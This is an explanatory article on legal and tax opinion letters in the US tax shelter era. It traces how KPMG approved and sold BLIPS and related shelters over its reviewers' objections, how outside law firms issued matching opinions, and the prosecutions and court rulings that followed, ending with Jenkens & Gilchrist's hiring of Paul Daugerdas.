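# Tax shelter opinion letters and the market for permissive legal opinions

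## What a legal opinion letter is and why clients pay for one

A legal opinion letter is a signed letter in which a lawyer or accountant states a conclusion about how the law applies to a transaction. Companies get them before they borrow, sell assets or claim a tax deduction, often mainly for a lender, investor or auditor who will not go ahead without one. Most such letters are routine and sound. Between the mid-1990s and 2008, though, some of the best-regarded law and accounting firms in the United States and Europe signed letters that let clients claim tax losses they had never suffered or keep debts out of their published accounts. Investigators later obtained many of these letters and the emails behind them, which provide an unusually good record of how professionals came to sign conclusions that their clients badly wanted.

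### The parts of the letter

Suppose a client has bought a share in a partnership, sold it at a loss on paper, and hopes that deducting the loss will save $4 million in tax. The lawyer's letter begins with a question, usually a narrow one, such as whether this taxpayer can deduct this loss this year under federal income tax law. It then sets out the facts. The lawyer has checked some of them against contracts and bank records, and assumes others, such as that the signatures are genuine. The rest are factual representations, which are statements, often by the client, that the lawyer takes as true. The client might represent that he expected to make a profit before tax and had no side agreement to sell the share back.

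The legal analysis takes up most of the pages. The conclusion comes next and is often a single sentence, worded to signal how confident the lawyer is. The lawyer then states the letter's limits: the areas of law the lawyer has not considered, the date after which the lawyer will not update the letter, and the people who may rely on it, typically only the addressee. A bank or auditor that wants to rely on the letter needs the lawyer's consent.

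Wood (2019), a practising tax lawyer, writes in *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion Standards* that clients tend to read the conclusion first and may skip the rest. But the conclusion holds only if the facts stated in the letter are true, and those facts are the easiest part to manipulate. When a client is unhappy with a conclusion, Wood explains, it looks bad to strengthen it without a new court decision or a new fact, so the professional may adjust the assumptions instead. For example, the opinion gets stronger if the lawyer can assume that two companies are unrelated. In one earlier shelter era, clients commonly signed certificates of their deep-seated profit motives, which everyone involved may have known were probably untrue. The legal reasoning in such a letter can be faultless but describe a different transaction from the client's actual one.

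Wood advises against giving an opinion to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), because a thorough one would show the agency the client's weak points. He thinks that in most cases the IRS will never see the opinion.

### The ladder of confidence levels

US tax advisers have a stock vocabulary for the conclusion. Wood attaches these rough odds to each rung, in every case the odds of winning if the IRS challenges the position:

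| Level of opinion | Rough chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | About 1 in 3 |
| Substantial authority | About 40% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| Should | About 60% or higher |
| Will | 90% or higher |

The lowest level is "not frivolous", at 10 to 20 percent, and lawyers rarely write opinions at that level. These percentages are conventions, and they vary between sources. Wood LLP's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before*, from the same lawyer's firm, puts reasonable basis at 20 or 25 percent. The official definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), gives no percentage. It describes reasonable basis as "a relatively high standard" that a merely arguable position does not meet.

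Under the Treasury regulation in the eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, a tax position has substantial authority if the weight of the statutes, rulings and cases supporting it is substantial in relation to the weight of those against it. More than one treatment of the same item can meet this standard, so two lawyers can give opposite advice and both be right that substantial authority supports it. Other professionals' opinions do not count as authority, so a client cannot meet the standard by collecting opinion letters. The adviser must also ignore the odds of an audit and judge the position as if the IRS will examine it, even though, as Wood remarks, clients know that it probably won't.

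For an ordinary tax position, substantial authority is enough to avoid the penalty for a substantial understatement of tax. Wood points out that a stronger opinion should give no more penalty protection, but that many clients want one anyway. For tax shelters, the corporate rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also required a company defending its position on legal grounds to show that it reasonably believed the position was more likely than not correct. The company could show this by relying on a professional's unambiguous opinion that the position met this standard. A great deal of money therefore came to depend on whether an adviser put the chances of success at 40 percent or 51 percent.

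Nobody can measure the strength of a legal argument precisely. Wood accepts that one competent adviser might say "more likely than not" where another says "should", but he finds it hard to see how one could say "reasonable basis" and another "will" unless one of them had the facts or the law wrong. "Substantial authority" and "more likely than not" are also adjacent levels, so an adviser under pressure to move from the first to the second would seldom have to say anything that a colleague could prove false.

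### Economic substance

The main legal obstacle for most shelters was economic substance, a judge-made doctrine requiring that a transaction change the taxpayer's position in some real way apart from tax. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that a court can deny the tax benefit of a transaction that fails this test, even if the transaction satisfies the literal words of the tax code.

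The economic substance doctrine goes back to *Gregory v. Helvering*, a 1935 Supreme Court case, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, by Preng, Webber and Vasquez, explains that a transaction must both meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax and serve a substantial purpose of the taxpayer's apart from that tax. In the shelter years, before this statute, courts applied the doctrine inconsistently.

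*Internal Revenue Service* (2003), testimony by GAO, Congress's audit agency, describes a company that began insuring the lives of 36,000 employees in 1993, with itself as the sole beneficiary. It borrowed against the policies at an average of 11 percent and deducted the interest and fees. Over 60 years, those costs would have exceeded the policies' benefits and cash value by several billion dollars. The plan was certain to lose money before tax, and only the deductions made it worth doing. The Tax Court called it a sham, and an appeals court agreed.

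Most cases depend on questions of fact, such as whether the transaction had a realistic chance of profit and what the client intended. The adviser writing the opinion may take these facts from the client's own representations. An adviser who accepts the client's word on profit has assumed the answer to much of the economic substance question.

### Why an honest lawyer may back a position that loses

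Taxpayers can have legitimate reasons to get an ordinary tax opinion. They may arrange their affairs in the most tax-efficient way, and Klehr's *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023), a law firm article, traces that freedom to the same *Gregory* case that gave rise to the limit on it. They also have to file returns before the law is settled. They can sometimes ask the IRS for a ruling in advance, but the IRS may not rule on unusual or difficult questions. An article in Tax Notes, a trade journal, reports a common complaint that the available rulings are the ones nobody needs.

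The economic substance doctrine is a good example of unsettled law. In November 2025 the Tax Court had its first chance to say when the 2010 statute applies. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) reports that the court held that judges must first decide whether the doctrine is relevant, which is a separate question from the two-part test. Five months later a divided federal appeals court used the doctrine against the telecommunications group Liberty Global, which lost its claim to a $110 million refund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026). Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* (2026) argues that the ruling offers no meaningful guidance and is in tension with a recent Tax Court opinion.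 The transaction dated from 2018, and a lawyer who that year gave such a plan a 55 percent chance of success could have been wrong despite being careful and honest.

The law also lets people act on positions that will probably lose. Outside tax shelters, a taxpayer who discloses an item on the return generally needs only a reasonable basis for it to avoid the understatement penalty. An opinion at that level can be useful because the client learns that the odds are poor. An adviser who writes it before the deal closes, as Wood recommends, can still get the contracts changed or talk the client out of the plan.

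### What a tax opinion is worth

Go back to the client with $4 million at stake. If he claims the loss and later loses in court, he owes the $4 million plus interest whatever letters he holds. The opinion matters for the penalty. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Imposition of accuracy-related penalty on underpayments*, the basic rate is 20 percent of the underpaid tax, rising to 40 percent for gross misvaluations, such as claiming to have paid several times an asset's true cost. That is a natural risk for a shelter that creates a loss by overstating what the client paid for something. Forty percent of $4 million is $1.6 million:

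- with an opinion that averts the penalty, he owes $4 million plus interest;
- with the 40 percent penalty, he owes $5.6 million plus interest.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a taxpayer avoids the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, and reasonable reliance on professional advice can establish both. The advice must consider all the relevant facts, including the taxpayer's purposes, and must not depend on unreasonable assumptions or on representations the taxpayer has reason to know are unlikely to be true. Congress withdrew this defence in 2010 for transactions that lack economic substance.

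An opinion that works protects the client from penalties, so if he loses, he ends up roughly where an ordinary return would have left him, minus interest and fees. If he wins, or nobody examines his return, he keeps $4 million. *Public Accountants and the Tax Shelter Industry* (Johnson 2003), a University of Texas law professor's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes the trade as one in which the seller took a fee for an opinion that freed clients from penalties on losses the seller knew to be artificial.

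Johnson's own arithmetic makes that story a little odd, however. He supposed a 10 percent chance of an audit, a 20 percent chance that the auditor spots the transaction, and a 50 percent chance that the government's good case survives litigation, which together give a 1 percent chance that the IRS ever corrects the error. He was arguing that, at those odds, only a penalty of 100 times the unpaid tax would deter someone who cares only about money. But at the same odds, the $1.6 million penalty has an expected cost of just $16,000 for the client above. If he cared only about money, he would not pay much to avoid that, and he might not buy an opinion at all.

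Some clients surely rated their chances of getting caught far higher than Johnson did, and with a 50% chance of losing, the protection would be worth $800,000. But I doubt clients buy opinions only as insurance, and Wood's account of his own clients suggests other reasons.

Some clients treat a strong opinion as proof that they were right. Some deals will not close without one because investors or bankers insist on it. And a person who would never cheat on a tax return may be willing to file one that a famous firm has approved, treating the letter more as permission than as insurance.

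### True-sale opinions

The accounting cases involve a different letter, the true-sale opinion, in which a lawyer concludes that a transfer of assets is a sale and not a disguised loan, so the seller's creditors could not reach the assets. Suppose a company transfers $100 million of customer loans to a special purpose entity (a company or trust created for one transaction, often to hold assets or debt off another company's balance sheet) and receives $100 million in cash. If the transfer is a sale, cash replaces the customer loans on the company's balance sheet and there is no new debt. If it is borrowing secured by the customer loans, they stay on the balance sheet and the company also records a $100 million debt, which makes it look more indebted even though it has the same cash.

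Under US accounting rules dating from the 1990s, a seller can take financial assets off its balance sheet only if, among other conditions, they are out of reach of the seller and its creditors, even in bankruptcy. Whether they are depends on property and insolvency law. A bankruptcy judge may look beyond the contract's use of the word "sale" and consider who loses money if the borrowers stop paying, or whether the seller has to take the assets back. Auditors aren't trained to predict how a judge would rule, so they ask for a lawyer's opinion as evidence and for permission to use it.

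No tax inspector checks this kind of opinion, even in theory. A court will normally test it only if the seller goes bankrupt, and by then investors will have relied on the accounts for years.

### Advice and products

In all these examples, a client brings a transaction to an adviser. In much of the shelter business of the late 1990s, the firm instead devised the transaction and then looked for clients. *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), based on an investigation of the accounting firm KPMG by staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws "a bright line difference" between answering a single client's question and developing a generic product to market to many buyers with the opinion attached. Traditionally, the staff wrote, the opinion came from an independent expert with no financial stake in the deal. With mass marketing, letters were mass-produced for a fee each,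 and sellers cited the letters' protection against penalties as a reason to buy.

GAO describes an early tax shelter in which an investment bank proposed an offshore partnership to a company with a large taxable gain. The other partner would be a foreign corporation that was indifferent to US tax. The partnership bought notes and quickly resold them, allocating most of the resulting gain to the foreign partner and about $100 million in later losses to the American one. The bank stood to earn $2 million, and it formed a series of such partnerships within a year. Two courts found that the transaction lacked economic substance.

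The line is not always clear. Selling the same good idea to several clients is normal practice, and the Senate staff acknowledged that generic shelters were not illegal in themselves. But an adviser who writes for hundreds of buyers has to describe the intentions of people he may never have met, so in practice he supplies their factual representations for them. He also has more to lose by giving an unfavourable answer, because he would lose every sale of the product rather than perhaps one client.

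The amount of tax lost to the shelters is uncertain. An IRS contractor estimated that the average annual loss from 1993 to 1999 was between $11.6 billion and $15.1 billion. The estimate rose from $9.0–12.1 billion in 1993 to $14.5–18.4 billion in 1999. By comparison, corporations paid almost $2 trillion in income tax over the decade from 1993, or a little under $200 billion a year, according to GAO. A separate IRS database listed $85 billion in potential losses by September 2003. It covered several years and included only transactions the agency knew about. Of the $85 billion, $33 billion came from transactions the IRS had formally declared to be tax avoidance, and $52 billion came from others that shared some features of abusive shelters.

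GAO, the Treasury, the IRS and the contractor itself all had doubts about the contractor's figures. The figures relied on IRS managers' judgments of what counted as abusive in cases that were still open, some of which the government might lose. They also covered only corporations with more than $250 million in assets, leaving out smaller companies, partnerships and the wealthy individuals who were among the shelter industry's best customers.

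## KPMG and BLIPS: a tax opinion approved over its reviewers' objections

BLIPS, the Bond Linked Issue Premium Structure, was a tax shelter for wealthy individuals with a large gain to report. KPMG approved it for sale in 1999, although some of its reviewers doubted that it would survive in court. The reviewers and their superiors argued for months, largely by email, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later obtained the messages. Senator Carl Levin, who opened the inquiry, traced it to the subcommittee's earlier work on Enron, which had turned up elaborate tax dodges (Levin 2003, *Statement of Senator Carl Levin*).

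### How a loan became a loss

Suppose a client has a gain of $20 million and wants a loss of the same size without actually losing $20 million. The Senate staff's worked example goes like this:

1. The client sets up a company that he alone owns and puts in $1.4 million in cash, which is 7 percent of the loss he wants.
2. A bank lends the company $50 million, nominally for seven years, at 16 percent interest. Because that rate is far above the market, the bank also pays the company $20 million up front, called a loan premium.
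3. The company puts all $71.4 million into a partnership with two affiliates of Presidio, an investment firm run by two former KPMG tax professionals. The affiliates add about $155,000. The partnership takes over the loan, and a swap with the bank brings the interest back down to a market rate.
4. The partnership changes most of the money into euros, with a contract to change it back in 30 to 60 days, and makes some small bets against other currencies.
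5. After 60 to 180 days the company leaves the partnership. The partnership repays the $50 million plus a "prepayment penalty" equal to whatever is left of the premium, so the bank gets back roughly $70 million.

The bank recovers the premium through above-market interest. If the market rate is 8 percent, a borrower who pays 16 percent on $50 million overpays by $4 million a year. Seven years of those overpayments, discounted at 8 percent, are worth about $20.8 million, so a bank can pay a $20 million premium at the start and still earn an ordinary return. In economic terms, the client has borrowed $70 million at the market rate.

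The tax claim depended on treating the debt as $50 million rather than $70 million. A partner's cost basis, the tax measure of his investment, is roughly what he put in minus any debts the partnership took over from him. If the debt was $70 million, the client's basis was $1.4 million and the scheme was useless. If the debt was only $50 million, because the premium was on paper only future interest, his basis was $21.4 million. He then left the partnership with assets worth a small fraction of that, sold them, and reported the difference as a loss.

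The bank took almost no risk, because the borrower had to keep cash or liquid securities worth 101 percent of the loan and premium as collateral. The collateral was subject to tight investment limits, and the bank could end the loan if it fell short. Only a small part of the money went into anything that could be called an investment.

The client's $1.4 million paid for all this. A Presidio email from May 2000 breaks down the 7 percent for a typical deal, and on a $20 million loss the main items come to:

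| Item | Share of the tax loss | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Management fees | 2.75% | $550,000 |
| KPMG | 1.25% | $250,000 |
| Bank fees | 1.25% | $250,000 |
| Net return to the investor class | 0.91% | $182,000 |
| Trading loss | 0.70% | $140,000 |

The remaining 0.14 percent covered interest and a guaranteed payment. Jeffrey Eischeid, the KPMG partner who led the BLIPS project, put the tax benefit at 20 to 45 percent of the loss, depending on the client's tax rate. A client would therefore spend $1.4 million to save $4 million to $9 million. The budget included a trading loss as a standard item, although the opinion letter would describe the transaction as an investment with a reasonable chance of profit.

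### FLIP, OPIS and SC2

BLIPS replaced a product called OPIS, which had replaced one called FLIP. Johnson's *Tales from the KPMG Skunk Works* (July 2005) explains how OPIS and FLIP worked. A shell entity in the Cayman Islands borrowed money from a foreign bank, bought shares in that bank, and sold them back to it a few weeks later. US law treats some share buy-backs as dividends, and then the seller cannot deduct what it paid for the shares. Under KPMG's theory, the unused cost moved to the American client, who also held shares in the bank. The client counted as related to the Cayman entity because he had bought options on it. He sold his own shares and reported the Cayman entity's cost as his loss.

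KPMG staff had criticised both products. In February 1998 Robert Simon, a senior tax professional, wrote a seven-page memo on OPIS, warning that the Cayman company was "extremely vulnerable" to being called a sham. A month later Jeffrey Stein, second in command of KPMG's tax practice, wrote that no one in his right mind would pay what FLIP clients were paying for their options. KPMG then sold FLIP to ten more customers, earning over $3 million in fees.

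KPMG also had to decide whether to register OPIS with the IRS as a tax shelter. In a May 1998 memo, Gregg Ritchie, another KPMG tax professional, assumed that the law required registration and recommended against it anyway. He calculated that an average deal would bring in $360,000 in fees and risk a penalty of at most $31,000, and noted that competitors didn't register their products either. KPMG's head of tax decided not to register. Lawrence DeLap, who was in charge of professional standards, told the Senate staff that he had recommended registering both OPIS and BLIPS and had been overruled each time.

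The fourth product in the Senate inquiry, SC2, was for owners of companies whose profits are taxed as the owner's personal income. An owner gave non-voting shares, often 90 percent of the total, to a tax-exempt body such as a pension fund. For two or three years, the company allocated most of its income to that body for tax purposes but paid out little or none of it. The owner then bought the shares back. KPMG staff first called the product S-CAEPS, pronounced "escapes", but dropped the name after a senior colleague warned that it would look bad in a file.

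### Three stages of approval

On paper, KPMG's review process was demanding. A new idea first went to a "Tax Lab", a meeting of six or more specialists who screened it for technical merit and revenue potential. It then went to Washington National Tax, the firm's top technical office, which had to approve the legal analysis. Finally, DeLap's department, Professional Practice, considered the wording of the opinion, the fees, the warnings to clients and the risk to the firm's reputation. KPMG's policy was to sell only products that could support a more-likely-than-not opinion, although the accountants' professional body asked for only about a one-in-three chance of winning.

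The review process was weaker than it looked because the people in it were also expected to bring in revenue. Eischeid was responsible both for getting BLIPS through review and for selling it afterwards. The technical office had its own revenue goals. In February 2000 Philip Wiesner, who had led the office during the BLIPS review, asked its partners to postpone non-revenue work for five months to meet those goals. DeLap's department also had fewer than ten people to review tax products, compared with well over a hundred in its counterpart on the audit side.

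### February to May 1999

Presidio brought the idea for BLIPS to KPMG in late 1998. On February 9, 1999, Eischeid reported that he expected approval in about a month. John Lanning, head of the tax practice, replied the next day that a month was "far too long" and asked how quickly the firm could get BLIPS to market. A few days later, Mark Watson, the technical office's lead reviewer for products sold to individuals, asked colleagues for a progress report and said he disliked the pressure as much as they did.

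Almost a dozen of the office's experts met on February 19. They identified six major issues, and Watson later told the Senate staff that most people left the room thinking BLIPS was "dead". Two of the office's most senior partners handled the hardest questions, including whether BLIPS had economic substance, and reported on March 5 that they had resolved them. Watson kept working on the issues assigned to him, and on April 27 he told DeLap that he would be comfortable with a more-likely-than-not opinion.

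At meetings on April 30 and May 1, Presidio explained how the deals would actually run. Watson wrote to DeLap on May 4 to withdraw his support, expecting to "catch hell" for the message. He gave three reasons: the chance of a profit was "possible, but remote", the bank could veto the investments, and the bank seemed to want its money back in about 60 days. He therefore doubted that a client could reasonably claim to have expected a profit, and he wondered whether a loan controlled so closely by the bank was a real loan.

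DeLap at first backed him, telling the tax leadership on May 7 that KPMG shouldn't approve a product for individuals when its top technical partner for such products opposed it. Lanning wrote the next day that he was amazed to hear of this objection so late, called it "the antithesis of 'speed to market'", and asked whether they should give up. On May 9 Richard Smith, a senior partner who supported BLIPS, asked another reviewer, Steven Rosenthal, whether he had concluded that the promised tax results were not more likely than not, and Rosenthal said he had.

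On the morning of May 10, Wiesner wrote that he had given his overall approval because he believed everyone had signed off on their own part, and that he was troubled to see the matter reopened. A few hours later, he told the leadership in a longer message that the outcome of any IRS challenge to BLIPS would depend on the facts, so the opinion was only as good as the factual representations behind it. He also asked whether they could trust Presidio to sell the deal on those facts. But he thought it was time to decide, and that the two main business questions were whether the opinion contained the right limiting "bells and whistles" and whether the fee was large enough to offset the risk of being sued. In his view, "we should be paid a lot of money here", since the IRS would clearly regard BLIPS as a tax shelter. Stein replied that he voted to go ahead.

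The part of Wiesner's message about money is hard to read as anything but cynical. He was right that the outcome depended on the facts, but Watson had just supplied some unfavorable ones.

Watson defended himself to Lanning the same day. "I want to make money as much as you do," he wrote, but he couldn't ignore information that raised doubts about whether the strategy worked. He said he had sent a colleague four more factual representations to add to the opinion and would move forward if people made them. That afternoon Wiesner, Smith, Watson and Rosenthal met and agreed to proceed. In his note of the meeting, Wiesner recorded one dissent, from Rosenthal, who accepted that reasonable people could disagree with him but could not reach a more-likely-than-not opinion on who the borrower really was.

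DeLap asked Watson on May 11 whether he was now comfortable. Watson replied that he didn't like BLIPS and would rather not be associated with it, but could "reluctantly live with" the opinion if the extra representations were made.

### How BLIPS got its final approval

DeLap and Watson gave the Senate staff different accounts of the next eight days. DeLap said that Watson's reply wasn't good enough, so he told Lanning in person that he would not approve BLIPS. Lanning was "not pleased" and told him to speak to Watson again. DeLap said he then telephoned Watson, who supported the product much more clearly, and that he approved BLIPS on May 19 because of that call. Watson didn't remember such a call. He said he had never clearly supported BLIPS after the May 1 meeting, and pointed out that DeLap normally insisted on written approvals.

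In 2003, both men had reason to prefer an account that made someone else responsible for the decision. Watson's later emails fit his account of what he thought better than they fit DeLap's, but they don't show whether the call took place. On July 22, after reading the draft loan documents, Watson told Wiesner and Smith that the currency trades would have to earn 240 percent a year to break even, and that the client had a huge incentive to leave the seven-year loan as soon as possible. He asked whether they were still comfortable with the economic substance, and they said they were.

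On August 4 he warned his superiors that he and several other partners remained sceptical that BLIPS would survive in court. In the same message he said he was prepared to release it because Smith and Wiesner were responsible for economic substance and thought the opinion was sound. Rosenthal wrote that he was still "seriously troubled" but would defer to the same two men. DeLap also approved BLIPS, and it went on sale. He declined to tell the Senate staff that he had ever personally concluded that it met the requirements of tax law. He said he had approved it after finding that the technical office had completed its review.

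Watson's consent in May is better described as conditional than as a change of mind, and the condition did very little to address his objection that a client could not reasonably claim to expect a profit. It required the client, the bank and Presidio to sign more statements, which could not improve the odds on the currency trades.

### Who wrote the client's beliefs

The most important of these statements concerned the client's motives. KPMG's standard BLIPS letter stated that the investor had "independently reviewed the economics" and believed he had a reasonable opportunity to earn a reasonable profit before tax. The Senate staff understood that this sentence appeared in substantially the same words in every BLIPS opinion letter. KPMG had written it without consulting the clients, most of whom probably couldn't have analysed such a complicated deal.

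Clients couldn't change the wording either. Joseph Jacoboni, who bought FLIP, alleged in a lawsuit that KPMG would not give him an opinion unless he signed a letter stating facts he did not know or understand, and that it refused to alter the letter. He said he held out for nearly two months, then signed as his tax deadline approached.

The banks were much better at resisting the statements they were asked to make. Eischeid asked Deutsche Bank to state that a loan with such a large premium was consistent with industry standards, because he wanted comfort that this was conventional lending. The bank refused. He asked twice more and reported that to say the bank was resisting was "an understatement". The final letter said only that the bank had approved the loan as consistent with its own credit and documentation standards, in light of whatever circumstances it considered relevant. Deutsche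 Bank had lawyers and could refuse to make a statement it thought was false, while a client with a tax return due was much less able to refuse.

Before BLIPS went on sale, DeLap had objected to another representation, that all the parties originally intended to stay for all three stages of the seven-year investment. He warned that nobody would believe it if 50 investors all left after the first stage. KPMG dropped the representation, and the clients did leave early, as he had feared. In February 2000, Wiesner wrote that, as he understood it, all 66 or more of the previous year's deals had been closed out by the end of the year and had triggered the tax loss. He raised this "somewhat reluctantly", as a problem for any future sales. He recommended that KPMG deliver the opinions for the existing deals and be done with BLIPS.

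Wiesner was writing before KPMG had delivered those letters. In May 1999 a reviewer could at least say that he was assuming what investors would believe and do, but by February 2000 the firm knew what dozens of them had done. Rosenthal concluded otherwise in March, when colleagues were trying to design a new version. He wrote that KPMG could not reasonably issue a more-likely-than-not opinion on the economic substance of any BLIPS product, old or new.

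### The second opinion

KPMG told clients that a second letter, from an outside law firm, would help protect them from penalties. In a risk memo, it warned SC2 clients that the IRS or a court might discount an opinion from a strategy's promoter, and suggested asking an independent adviser to concur.

The outside firm for FLIP, OPIS and BLIPS was Brown & Wood, a New York law firm that later became part of Sidley Austin Brown & Wood, and the lawyer was a partner named R. J. Ruble. His independence was doubtful from early on. In December 1997 he wrote that his managing partner had approved an arrangement with KPMG to jointly develop and market tax products and share the fees. Under a proposal in a KPMG memo from March 1998, KPMG, Brown & Wood and the firm carrying out the transactions would split the net profit evenly on a deal with a 7 percent fee, after a share went to whoever had found the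 client.

Ruble belonged to the working group that developed OPIS, and he worked on his BLIPS opinion alongside the KPMG staff writing theirs. In September 1999 the two sides exchanged drafts and compared them, in his words "to make sure we each cover everything the other has". Many paragraphs in the two finished letters were virtually identical. Both letters relied on the same factual representations, so both opinions failed if the client's statement about profit was untrue.

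The letters to different clients were also nearly identical, and some clients never spoke to the law firm. Henry Camferdam, who bought a similar shelter called COBRA from Ernst & Young, testified to another Senate committee that he never talked to anyone at Brown & Wood and that his documents came through the accountants.

Brown & Wood charged at least $50,000 for each letter on the three KPMG products. A KPMG email from May 2000 lists Brown & Wood's BLIPS fee as 0.3 percent of the tax loss, or $60,000 on a loss of $20 million. An IRS agent, citing an email from October 1997, reported that the law firm collected a fee whenever KPMG mentioned its opinion in a sales pitch to someone who went on to buy, even if the client never took the letter. The Senate staff described this term in some places as part of BLIPS, but the email's subject line points to FLIP, and BLIPS did not yet exist when the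 email was sent.

The IRS alleged that the firm issued about 600 opinions on at least 13 tax products, for several accounting firms and promoters. After the first letter for a product, the main work was changing the client's name. At $50,000 each, 600 letters would have brought in $30 million.

The opinions also helped persuade the other participants. Deutsche Bank staff, considering whether the bank should take part in BLIPS, noted in an internal memo that KPMG and Brown & Wood had both attested that the transactions were sound from a tax perspective. The bank knew that BLIPS was about tax, and one of its officials wrote that its tax department had asked for no audit trail on the tax risk. John Ross, a senior executive, approved the product in August 1999 on condition that the bank limit it to 25 customers and keep a low profile. The bank later took part in more than 50 BLIPS transactions.

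### What KPMG sold and earned

In an internal marketing presentation from June 1999, KPMG told staff to look for clients willing to take an aggressive position, and rated BLIPS at about 10 on a risk scale of 1 to 10. KPMG sold it to 186 people. DeLap ordered a halt to sales in the autumn of 1999, but he let colleagues complete sales to clients they had already approached, and Lanning's office overruled him to allow a few more.

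| Product | Buyers | KPMG's fees, by its own count |
|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 80 people | $17 million |
| OPIS | 111 people | $28 million |
| BLIPS | 186 people | $53 million |
| SC2 | 58 companies | $26 million |

Other documents put the BLIPS fees closer to $80 million. KPMG's standard fee was 1.25 percent of the losses claimed, which comes to $55 million on the 186 buyers' $4.4 billion, so KPMG's own figure is plausible as a total of standard fees. BLIPS reduced federal tax by $1.4 billion for the 169 buyers with recorded information, many times what KPMG earned on either figure.

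In September 2000, the IRS issued a notice that losses from BLIPS and similar deals were artificial and not deductible. It issued a notice on FLIP and OPIS in August 2001.

### KPMG's defence

KPMG used standard letters, set sales targets and had a telemarketing centre in Indiana that called thousands of companies about SC2. These practices are hard to reconcile with KPMG's position that it had never been a tax shelter promoter. In its dispute with the IRS over documents, it described itself as a professional firm giving clients one-on-one advice about their own tax situations.

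At the Senate hearings in November 2003, KPMG put more emphasis on how it had changed. Eischeid and Smith, who was by then vice chair of tax services, both testified. According to Frontline's *KPMG's Senate Testimony*, the first point in Eischeid's prepared defence was that KPMG no longer marketed aggressive strategies such as these four. Accounting Today's *KPMG on Hot Seat at Tax Shelter Hearing* reports that the firm had closed two practices that developed tax strategies, along with the Tax Innovation Center, which packaged them for sale. KPMG also insisted that the shelters had not been illegal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Urges Crackdown on Tax Shelter Abuse*.

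This last point was stronger in 2003 than it may seem now. No court had yet ruled on BLIPS, and KPMG had approved it more than a year before the IRS notice. Smith and Wiesner were experienced tax lawyers or accountants who had told their colleagues that the position was more likely than not to win, and the emails don't prove that they disbelieved it. Even Rosenthal thought reasonable people could disagree about the borrower. But the defence is much weaker on profit, because Presidio itself had said that a profit was unlikely and KPMG continued to attribute the opposite belief to its clients.

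The IRS later offered buyers of the earlier products, FLIP and OPIS, a settlement in which they gave up 80 percent of their losses and still faced penalties, and 92 percent of the buyers it had identified accepted. Johnson treats this as about 450 independent judgements by the buyers' first-class lawyers that the shelters would fail. He had agreed to be an expert witness for buyers suing KPMG, and he probably reads too much into the settlements, since people also settle to avoid the cost and worry of a trial. Still, a client who cared only about the money would accept a certain 20 percent of the loss only if he thought his chance of keeping all of it was roughly one in five or less, whereas KPMG had told these clients that their chances were better than even.

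### Prosecutions and court rulings

By June 2005 KPMG was negotiating with the Justice Department to avoid an indictment and publicly admitted "unlawful conduct". In August it signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the firm meets agreed terms. KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing, agreed to pay $456 million, and accepted an outside monitor and permanent limits on its tax practice. A judge dismissed the charge in early 2007.

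Prosecutors also charged 19 individuals, including Lanning, Stein, Wiesner, Smith, Eischeid and DeLap. Watson, who had objected in May 1999 but agreed a week later, was also among the 19. Prosecutors did not charge Rosenthal.

Most of these cases never reached a jury. In *United States v. Stein*, Judge Lewis Kaplan found that the government had violated the right to counsel of former KPMG employees by pressuring the firm to stop paying their legal fees, and in 2007 he dismissed the charges against 13 of them. An appeals court upheld the dismissal the next year. The ruling did not address whether BLIPS was lawful or whether the seven men who had approved or promoted it had done anything wrong.

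Four defendants went to trial in 2008. The jury convicted Ruble and Presidio's two founders, John Larson and Robert Pfaff, of tax evasion and acquitted a former KPMG partner, David Greenberg. Larson received about ten years in prison, Pfaff about eight and Ruble six and a half. Sidley, which had acquired Ruble's practice through a merger, paid the IRS a penalty of $39.4 million in 2007 and avoided criminal charges.

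The main court test of BLIPS itself was *Klamath Strategic Investment Fund v. United States*, brought by partnerships belonging to two Texas lawyers. In 2006 the trial judge accepted the shelter's central technical argument, that the duty to repay the premium did not count as a debt that reduced the investors' basis. The following year he disallowed the losses anyway because the transactions lacked economic substance, the issue Watson had kept raising. An appeals court agreed in 2009.

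The two investors lost their deductions but avoided the penalties, because the courts found that they had relied reasonably and in good faith on professional advice. In 2012 the Tax Court rejected the loss claimed by Scott Blum, an entrepreneur who had bought OPIS from KPMG, and upheld penalties against him. An appeals court affirmed the next year. Blum had signed a statement that he had independently reviewed the economics of the deal, which he had not done, and the court held that he could not rely on an opinion based on that statement.

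## Jenkens and Gilchrist: a law firm that sold shelters and the opinions supporting them

KPMG's salespeople had to get BLIPS past reviewers who could object. At Jenkens & Gilchrist, a Dallas law firm, the same small team in the Chicago office designed tax shelters, sold them and wrote the opinion letters supporting them. Paul Daugerdas, who led the team, took at least half of almost every dollar his shelters earned for the firm.

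### Hiring Daugerdas

Daugerdas approached Jenkens in 1998. He said he sold shelters to wealthy clients, partly for a percentage of the tax they saved, and three former partners remembered him offering to bring in as much as $6 million a year. None of the firm's lawyers brought in nearly that much by billing for their time. Jenkens was a medium-sized firm that wanted to grow and had recently lost some tax lawyers, and Daugerdas offered to bring several with him, according to a 2007 newspaper account carried by the legal news site LawFuel.

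Some of the firm's lawyers worried about attracting the IRS's attention. Toby Gerber, then a partner, recalled telling a management meeting that there was no sense in going ahead if the firm might be crossing a line. William Durbin, a board member who later became chairman, argued that Daugerdas would be profitable from the first day and that hiring him was "not a terribly risky" way to open in Chicago. The board approved the hire unanimously. Both men were speaking after the firm collapsed, so Gerber's objection may have been milder at the time. Durbin blamed himself and said he wished he had been more courageous.

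In *Taxes and Death*, a case study of the firm, Regan (2010) argues that competitive pressure is too general an explanation, and that one has to look at a firm's particular market and the culture that develops in it. Jenkens was trying to become a national firm, so a lawyer who could immediately pay for a new office was worth more to it than to a firm that already had one.

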